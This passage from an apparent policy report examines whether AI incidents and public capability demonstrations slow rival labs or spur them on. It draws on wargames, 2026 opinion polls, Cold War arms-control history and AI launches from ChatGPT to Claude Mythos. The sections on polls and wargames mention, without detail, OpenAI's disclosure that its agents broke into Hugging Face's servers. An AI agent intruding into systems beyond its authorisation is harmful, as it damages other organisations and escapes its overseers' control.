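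Teams rarely agreed to slow down. When they did, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with significant research resources broke its promise. The facilitator made cheating harder when the teams had put more work into verification, so the game was built on the assumption that monitoring helps and did not test it.

Players did not respond to danger as the fire alarm argument would predict. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait. No team ever delayed at that point because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the risks well and had spent the game warning others about them. Teams in some games did pause earlier, and this often led to better outcomes. This fits the idea that restraint is easier before competitors near the end of the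 race, but the teams that paused early may have been more cooperative from the start.

These lessons are the impressions of three people who helped design the game, ran sessions and co-wrote the paper. The paper gives no count of thefts, attacks or broken agreements, and facilitators filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games. The three regularly compared notes, so their recollections are not independent, as they acknowledge. A colleague who had not run any games led the discussion in which they pooled their answers, but he relied on their recollections.

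The rules also encouraged some of what the facilitators saw, such as players stealing models. Each team had a "cyber power" score and could take secret actions every turn, and the victory conditions rewarded getting ahead. The sessions are useful for showing what could happen, such as a laggard attacking instead of trying to catch up, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen.

Newer exercises have begun to use real incidents. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) uses a Long Game Project exercise about the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, with seven roles that include the lab, the investigators, a regulator and rival labs. However, the study tested whether AI systems can referee such exercises fairly. Its players followed fixed scripts and never reacted to the referee's rulings, so it cannot show how rival labs would respond to the news. A more informative exercise would run the same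 scenario many times, tell only some groups of players about a rival's progress, and count the actions each group took.

### Opinion before and after the events of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. If frightening news about AI creates political will, support for regulation or a slowdown should have risen after at least one of these dates.

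The closest comparison for Mythos is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The centre surveyed about 1,300 American adults in February and March and a similar number between 16 June and 19 July. In the second survey, 68 per cent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, statistically unchanged from the first. In the same survey, 39 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 42 per cent in the first. Samples of this size could miss a change of up to about five points, but they rule out a large one.

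Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent over the same months, the biggest change the centre had measured on any AI question. Opposition was as high among people who used AI often as among those who used it a little. Nothing in the survey links the rise to Mythos, and local worries such as energy costs are a more likely cause. Yet local opposition could slow AI development more directly than a general wish for regulation, since developers need data centres to train and run their models. It would have less effect if companies could easily build elsewhere.

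Longer trends also show little sign of a Mythos effect. In its annual survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in late June 2026. Some opinions had also soured before Anthropic announced Mythos. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. Anyone comparing polls from spring 2025 and summer 2026 could easily mistake this earlier rise for an effect of Mythos.

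The timing of the polls makes it harder to assess how the Hugging Face disclosure affected public opinion. Annenberg's second survey ended two days before the disclosure on 21 July. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers 5,154 adults interviewed between 5 July and 1 August, so some answered before the disclosure and some after. Fifty-nine per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The share who said they were angry about AI had risen from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent, but other news over more than a year and a half could also explain the rise. Comparing people interviewed just before the disclosure with those interviewed just after would be more informative, but the published summary combines them.

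Other results from the Rutgers survey suggest that party politics affects trust in AI at least as much as any incident does. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 per cent and overall confidence barely changed. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that period, which may explain the reversal better than the behaviour of any AI model does.

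By September, pollsters were reporting more alarm. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) was based on a survey of 18–21 September, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. By then, Coxon and OpenAI's chief scientist had already given their public warnings, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* states that it followed a week of such warnings. Any rise in concern could be a response to the warnings, to the Hugging Face incident, or to both. Many people may also first hear of an incident from an insider's public warning, in which case the two effects cannot be fully separated.

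Comparing results from different pollsters can be misleading. In May, 71 per cent of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a figure of 64 per cent from a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The lower figure does not show that Americans became more relaxed about AI after Hugging Face, because the polls used different panels and may have worded the question differently.

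The wording of a survey question alone can shift answers more than most real events do. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about government oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. Support for banning local data centres was 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres with safeguards. That 19-point difference is larger than the rise Annenberg recorded over four months. The institute is an advocacy group and its questions spelled out the dangers that regulation would address, so the level of support is less informative than how much it varied with the wording.

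None of these polls isolates the effect of an incident. The AI Policy Institute varied the questions but not what people had read beforehand. A survey experiment could isolate the effect by showing a random half of respondents a report of the Hugging Face intrusion, asking everyone the same questions about slowing down and competing with China, and repeating them some months later.

### Whether concern lasts, and whether it matters to voters

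Public concern about AI can last. Pew's measure of it rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, as ChatGPT and its competitors spread, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. This is some evidence against the fear that people quickly get used to AI and stop worrying. But the rise followed the release of products that millions of people could try, rather than a single accident, and three years of steady concern did not stop the race from accelerating.

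Using AI does not seem to make people more worried, either. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of the heaviest users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and other characteristics. People who already like AI are presumably more likely to use it, so this does not prove that using it reassures them. Still, it is some evidence against the argument that public release helps people to grasp the danger. Rutgers found that daily users were much more confident that they understood AI but scored 49 per cent on a test of basic facts, compared with an average of 48 per cent for everyone.

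Americans put safety ahead of beating China when pollsters ask them to choose. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April that most voters would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September survey by the Associated Press and NORC in which about 80 per cent of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. But people can support both caution at home and holding a rival back. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats favoured export controls to keep AI from adversaries. Because each of these polls measured opinion only once, they cannot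 show whether incidents make voters more or less eager to race.

Few voters treat AI as a reason to choose one candidate over another. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June, almost two months after the Mythos announcement. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues, and only about 2 per cent were in both groups. A politician reading this poll would see broad approval for regulating AI but little electoral risk in failing to do it.

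## What earlier technologies show: Sputnik, nuclear tests and accidents, and hidden weapons programmes

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but few choose a candidate because of it. Dangerous technology mattered more to politicians in 1960, when John F. Kennedy ran for president partly on the claim that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles, although it was actually ahead. Politicians and generals had spent three years reacting to the widely known Sputnik satellite and to Soviet missiles they could not count.

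### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 26 August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Some American officials did not believe it. The claim became much harder to doubt on 4 October, when the Soviets used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and anyone with a suitable radio could pick up its signal.

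President Dwight Eisenhower saw little reason for alarm about Sputnik. As *Eisenhower for Our Time* recounts, he had never treated the American satellite programme as a race, and a defence official told him that an army rocket could have put a satellite into orbit at least a year earlier. He still agreed to raise defence spending by more than he thought necessary. Many historians describe a public panic that he failed to calm, but Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans did not panic. In his account, the alarm came from politicians and journalists, and from defence companies and scientists who saw a chance to get government money. If he is right, a demonstration can speed up a race without frightening the public, as long as it gives influential people an argument for what they already want.

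New federal spending followed Sputnik within a year. Peterson (2019) describes the National Defense Education Act of September 1958, which put millions of dollars into education, as a response to the launch. The space agency NASA opened a month later, and by 1966 it received 4.4 per cent of the federal budget, according to the magazine Distillations. According to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by Bird and Bird published by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the United States also started or accelerated about a dozen long-range weapons programmes at once.

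Sputnik was a poor guide to Soviet military strength. Soviet engineers needed a very powerful rocket partly because they could not yet make light instruments. Their warheads were still too big for the nose cone, and their guidance systems lagged behind American ones. But outsiders saw only the rocket and had to guess how many more the Soviet Union was building.

US intelligence greatly overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Late in 1957, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 ICBMs by 1960 and Air Force intelligence expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. By the end of 1960, the Soviet Union had deployed two. The first American ICBM had entered service in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one.

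Both sides had reasons to exaggerate the Soviet missile force. The US Air Force could expect more missiles if the Soviet force looked large. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. Historians on the JFK Library panel *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* explained that he was short of money. In late 1959, he decided to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumer goods, and he bluffed to hide the resulting weakness. The bluff encouraged the Americans to build more missiles, which left him further behind.

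Eisenhower could not call the bluff without revealing the secret U-2 spy planes. At one Senate hearing, the head of the CIA refused to discuss the latest estimates, so a senator asked him to divide 36 by 12. The next day, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA head had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead.

Satellites eventually corrected the mistake. In August 1960, the first fully successful Corona spy satellite took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, according to Bird and Bird. But analysts needed another year to show that there were no missiles across a vast country. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, when the true number was four. The declassified estimate, published by the US State Department as *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), shows that the agencies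 had good coverage of just over half of the most likely areas. Air Force intelligence dissented and estimated about 50, partly because it thought that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy implied a substantial force.

Better information changed beliefs more than spending. Bird and Bird credit the new estimate with making American weapons purchases more rational in 1962 and 1963, but the United States still built 1,000 ICBMs. Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why it needed so many. According to Tim Naftali, one of the historians on the panel, the reason was political, because nobody wanted to be blamed if the Soviets later began a large programme of their own. By then the factories, budgets and promises were in place. Companies and governments that have already ordered computing power for an AI race might be just as slow to cancel their orders when they learn that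 a rival is weak.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1961, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was ahead. Naftali thinks this helped cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Khrushchev now knew that the Americans had seen through his bluff. He responded by putting pressure on the United States around the world and eventually sending missiles to Cuba, from where even medium-range weapons could reach American cities. Naftali finds it odd that nobody in Kennedy's government suggested telling Khrushchev privately, since the president and his brother had a back channel to him.

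Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, so the speech was at most one cause among several. Bird and Bird see a benefit in exposing his bluff, which had helped him during a confrontation over Berlin. But the episode suggests that news of a large lead doesn't always calm a race. In the formal models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a laggard that learns it is far behind has little reason to take risks, but those models leave out options that Khrushchev had.

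An American U-2 photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. Kennedy learned of them two days later and kept them secret until he told the public on 22 October. In that time, many of his advisers switched from supporting an air strike to a naval blockade. On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Publicity put both leaders under pressure to settle, but secrecy gave Kennedy time to think and let him make a concession that would have been hard to defend in public.

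During the crisis, messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. Eight months later, in June 1963, the two governments reached the first agreement after the crisis, which was to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. It was a distant forerunner of the channel for AI incidents that Washington announced with Beijing in 2026. The hotline made an accidental war less likely but did not limit weapons. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force, and by 1970 it had more land-based ICBMs than the United States.

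Even the American government did not know how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis had been. Americans learned only decades later that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons at the time and could have used them against an invasion.

### Castle Bravo and the test ban

The second agreement after the Cuban crisis, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, originated in an accident nine years earlier. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

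The story broke in Japan when the boat reached port two weeks after the test. Within weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and by late 1955 more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Protest spread to other countries as scientists found fallout in milk and children's teeth.

Experts also learned things from the ash that the American government wanted to keep secret. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out from Japanese measurements that much of the bomb's energy must have come from splitting uranium in a final stage, which also explained why the fallout was so heavy. Evidence that alarmed the public could therefore also help a rival's weapons designers.

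Protest did not produce a quick agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing voluntarily in late 1958, more than four years after Castle Bravo. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States soon resumed testing too. The Soviet Union had prepared for its tests during the pause, which is the kind of hidden breach that worries people who study AI agreements.

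Negotiators wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on inspections. Other countries could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but an underground test could look like a small earthquake. By early 1963, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to investigate suspicious tremors. Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies and offered no more than three. The negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could check without entering the other's territory.

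The treaty reduced fallout, the danger that people could see, but it did not stop the arms race. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the air for years. The other powers moved their tests underground, and most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place after the treaty. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. With less fallout to alarm people, the protest movement shrank. Rules that remove an AI system's visible harms could similarly take away the public's reason for opposing an AI race without slowing it.

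### Why governments rarely agree to inspections

In the dispute over underground tests, inspectors who could have caught cheating might also have learned military secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this trade-off using a deal in which one state promises not to arm and the other monitors it. The deal fails if monitoring reveals so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep to the deal.

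Their formula shows how good monitoring has to be to deter cheating. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 unit and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 60 units to the cheater. If we ignore the delay before the payoff, the expected gain from cheating is 5 units. If the cheater would lose 10 units from the deal collapsing, it will keep its promise only if the chance of exposure is at least 50 per cent. Success always exposes the programme, which accounts for 10 percentage points, so monitors must catch about 44 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. If the weapon were worth 80 units, they would have to catch about 67 per cent.

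In the model, if inspection carried no military risk, states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state promising not to arm could let inspectors look everywhere. Fear of cheating alone therefore cannot explain why arms control is rare.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and journalists could count them. Aircraft were harder to limit this way because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Checking limits on air and land forces would have required inspectors. British officials opposed inspections partly because these would have revealed how few supplies Britain had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

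Satellites later made missiles easier to monitor, as spies had done for battleships. US-Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellite photography, which let each side count the other's launchers. The agreement did not limit the warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count, and both sides soon added more warheads.

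Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s, the Americans wanted the right to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time. They realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories, and decided that they could not accept their own proposal. In the second round of talks, they asked for access to a single missile factory. They also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had concluded that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than endanger them. In 1987, the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. The treaty limited competition, and it depended more on well-designed inspections than on any public scare.

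When no such design exists, honest states can look guilty. By 1996, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared for his life, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and had used earlier inspections for spying. Inspectors wanted to visit his palaces and question staff in the office that ran his personal security. American officials saw his refusal as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Similarly, an AI company that refuses to let inspectors into its data centres might be hiding a forbidden training run or only protecting its trade secrets.

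### What secrecy did

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, cost about two billion dollars, but only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, agreed not to look into the project and learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

Soviet intelligence knew much more. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately gave the plans for the bomb to their Soviet handlers, according to the Belfer Center's *80th Anniversary of the Trinity Test*. The secrecy itself was also a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

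Secrecy also kept Congress and the public from asking whether the project should continue, because they did not know it existed. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found strong evidence that Germany was far from building one. Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed and the work did not slow.

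The United States revealed the atomic bomb to the world by dropping one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. He had known about the American project for years, and spies had told him what was possible and how to do it, but he gave his own scientists nothing like this priority until the public demonstration made the bomb urgent. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was a replica of the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to Fortune (2023). American analysts had thought 1953 was the most likely date. American aircraft detected the fallout within days, and Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb four months after announcing the Soviet test.

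Biological weapons show what can happen when a country gives up a weapon and its rival does not believe it. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and three years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its own programme behind a network of apparently civilian laboratories, until it employed tens of thousands of people. Scientists in the programme later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

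The programme came close to exposure in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but several Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1989, a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain and revealed the scale of the programme. In 1992, thirteen years after the leak, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. The accident did almost nothing to restrain the programme, because outsiders could not prove what had caused the deaths.

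These two cases may make secrecy look worse than it is, because historians know only about secrets that came out. A government may have abandoned a dangerous project before any rival learned of it and had a reason to copy it, and historians would not know to count that as a success of secrecy.

### Chernobyl and the conditions for an agreement

The Soviet Union also tried to hide the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986, but radiation crossed its borders, and workers at a Swedish power station detected it on 28 April. Sweden asked questions, and Moscow admitted that evening that there had been an accident. In August, Soviet experts gave a detailed account to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. In September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear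 accidents and one on helping each other to deal with them.

Earlier secrecy had made the Chernobyl accident more likely. A similar reactor near Leningrad had suffered a serious accident in 1975, and tests in 1983 had revealed a dangerous flaw in the control rods' design. The operators at Chernobyl did not know enough about either. This is good evidence that engineers need to hear about failures, whether or not the public does.

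The conventions were easy to accept, since no country gained an advantage by hiding an accident that its neighbours would soon detect. They did not limit the number of reactors or require safer designs. Chernobyl may have had a larger effect on the nuclear arms race through its influence on Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, who later said that it had helped him to imagine a nuclear war much more clearly. He signed the missile treaty with the United States the year after the accident, although Coe and Vaynman put more weight on the new approach to inspections to explain the treaty.

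Unlike Chernobyl, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania produced no treaties. Part of a reactor melted, but the research group AI Impacts judges the harm too small to measure. The American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own power stations, and regulators continued to tighten their rules. Other governments studied the accident but saw no need for a treaty. After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators modelled an international association on the American institute.

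Comparing these accidents with the ozone hole and the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that warnings lead to international agreements most readily under five conditions: an organisation that can bring governments together already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments want the same thing, and somebody has a workable solution ready. The table applies these conditions to the other cases as well, though some of the entries are debatable.

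| Event | Organisation | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Shared interests | Ready solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not until 1963 | Only for tests visible from outside | Partial test ban after nine years |
| Sputnik, 1957 | No | Yes | None | No | No | No limits on missiles |
| Cuban crisis, 1962 | No | Yes | Mostly threatened | Briefly | Yes | Hotline after eight months |
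| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No treaty |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No | Disputed | No | No | No | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Suspected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol after two years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions after five months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Agreement after five years, without the United States |

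Chernobyl met all five conditions and produced the fastest agreement. But the Cuban missile crisis led to an agreement almost as quickly, with no established organisation and little physical harm. When governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage ozone, scientists had not yet confirmed that these chemicals caused the hole over Antarctica. Shared interests look more important than either an organisation or a clear cause. The chemical company DuPont had been a powerful opponent of regulation, but came to support it because it had developed profitable substitutes.

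Countries can share interests even when they are not on friendly terms. A War on the Rocks analysis of past agreements finds that arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders within months of nearly going to war, because coming so close had frightened them both.

The five conditions resemble an older theory of how laws change. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a policy window opens when an urgent problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood come together. The window usually closes soon, so people with a prepared plan have a large advantage. Sputnik opened a window for supporters of federal spending on education, which American Heritage says had long been fought over. It also opened one for people who wanted to race and already had plans for new missiles.

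The conditions also don't indicate whether an agreement will slow a competition. The Montreal Protocol did much more than the Chernobyl conventions or the hotline because it phased out the dangerous product itself. AI companies have no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, a safer product that would earn them as much as the most capable models do.

### How far the comparison goes

With five conditions and eight cases, almost any pattern can look convincing. All eight cases are also famous, mostly because something dramatic followed or nearly did. A fairer test would list every serious nuclear, chemical and biological accident, including the forgotten ones, and record what governments did after each. It is also hard to measure how long a response took when more than one event may have led to it. The test ban came nine years after Castle Bravo but only nine months after the Cuban crisis, and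 nobody can say how much each contributed.

Most of these technologies are also easier to count than software. Coe and Vaynman themselves expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and look nothing like civilian ships. A data centre is large too, but from the outside it looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or running a shopping website. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. That was fairly easy for missiles, but the AI model that a government fears may be the same one that its own companies and citizens use every day.

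## What rivals and governments did after AI capabilities were shown in public, 2022 to 2026

Historians still disagree about how many of the weapons programmes that followed Sputnik would have gone ahead without it. It is similarly hard to tell whether an AI launch is a response to a rival's, and the problem comes up far more often because the leading companies release something new every few weeks. One of them usually has a product to announce soon after a rival does, and commentators tend to call it a response.

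A company's response is good evidence of pursuit only if the company had not already scheduled it and it speeds up work on more capable AI. Training a frontier model takes months, so a model released two weeks after a rival's announcement was almost certainly already in training by then. Better defences don't count, and neither does launching a finished model early, although a company that does so may have cut short its safety checks.

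### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a comparable system, LaMDA, which it had announced in May 2021 but had let few outsiders try. In mid-December, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more cautious than a small startup because a chatbot that made things up would do more damage to its reputation.

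Google soon became less cautious. Grant and Metz (2022) reported in the New York Times article *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* that Google's management had declared an emergency and moved teams onto AI products. A month later, Grant's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (2023) described plans for more than 20 new products that year. Google also intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, and had set up a "green lane" to speed up approval by the staff who checked whether products were fair and ethical.

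Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public on 21 March. Alba and Love of Bloomberg reported in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) that one employee who had tried Bard had called it "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

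Google's actions after Bard are better evidence of pursuit than Bard itself, which would not pass the second test alone because it ran on technology that Google already had. In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and its chief executive said the merger would significantly accelerate progress. The combined group released the first Gemini models that December. Google may have considered a merger before ChatGPT, but the leaked plans and the change from its earlier caution make Google's response the clearest case of pursuit on record.

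Google learned from ChatGPT that public demand was surprisingly high, but little about what was technically possible. One widely quoted estimate put ChatGPT's users at 100 million within two months. The formal models in which rivals learn about each other's capabilities leave out information about demand, and a test score or a safety warning could hardly have conveyed it. ChatGPT's commercial success also exposed a threat to Google's search business, which gave the company a reason to hurry even if it had no interest in reaching AGI first.

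Some of the launches that followed ChatGPT were not reactions to it. OpenAI had finished pre-training GPT-4 months before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's release of Claude is harder to classify. The company had a working version of the chatbot by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race, and released it in March 2023. By then the race had already started, so there was less reason to hold it back.

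The first government responses mostly concerned privacy and content. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and let it return four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April, and the White House summoned the heads of four AI companies in May. European legislators, who had been working on the AI Act since 2021, added duties for makers of general-purpose models. None of these measures stopped anyone from training a larger model. Thousands of people signed an open letter in March asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading developer paused.

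### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek published an account of how it had trained R1, which OpenAI had not done for its o1 model. A figure of about $5.6 million circulated widely as the price of catching up with America, but it covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek had built R1, and left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips.

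On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company. Investors seemed to conclude that developers would need fewer chips. If they had been right, R1 might have slowed the growth in computing power, but the large American companies kept to their spending plans or raised them. These plans are also poor evidence that the companies were trying to catch up with R1. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of spending on data centres before R1 came out, and OpenAI and its partners unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, only one day after R1's release.

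Sam Altman wrote on 27 January that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He was promising earlier releases, which doesn't show that OpenAI sped up development in response to R1. The company's next model, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, about when it had said in December that it would, though Altman may have moved other launches.

The pressure within China is easier to see. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Max model on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, when most of the country was off work, and compared it favourably with DeepSeek's V3. In February, it promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing infrastructure over three years. Alibaba had probably already finished the model and rushed its release. The spending is more likely to have been an attempt to catch up, though a budget of that size would normally take longer than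 a month to prepare.

President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Several governments kept DeepSeek's app off official devices, and Italy blocked it over privacy. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei estimated that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost that was low but roughly in line with the falling cost of AI. He thought the episode made restrictions on chip exports more important. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek's, but his reading was more accurate than that of investors, who had treated the cost of one training run as the cost of the whole project. Americans overestimated DeepSeek much as they had Khrushchev, although DeepSeek had published a fairly careful paper rather than boasting.

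### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to show what its model Mythos Preview could do without giving others the same capability. On 7 April 2026, it described a few flaws that the model had found and software makers had already repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. For many flaws that nobody had repaired yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known.

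Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The announcement prompted defenders to act. By early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

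OpenAI appeared to respond quickly. On 14 April, it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, an existing model adjusted to refuse fewer requests from security professionals, and widened access to its programme for vetted users. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the new model apparently OpenAI's answer to Mythos, but noted that the access programme dated from February. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April and announced a limited preview of another security model on 7 May in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

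None of this passes both tests. The programme was older than the announcement, GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of GPT-5.4 adjusted for defensive work, and OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5.5 from scratch in two weeks. Mythos Preview may have brought some of the dates forward, but Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether it did. Ding adds that Anthropic published test scores along with its warning, so even if OpenAI had sped up, nobody could say whether the danger or the scores had prompted it.

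The scores gave OpenAI a target. It previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, eighty days after the Mythos announcement. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much output. It also reported more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent on automated attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. The new model came with more capability and more precaution, and the April announcement could have encouraged either or neither.

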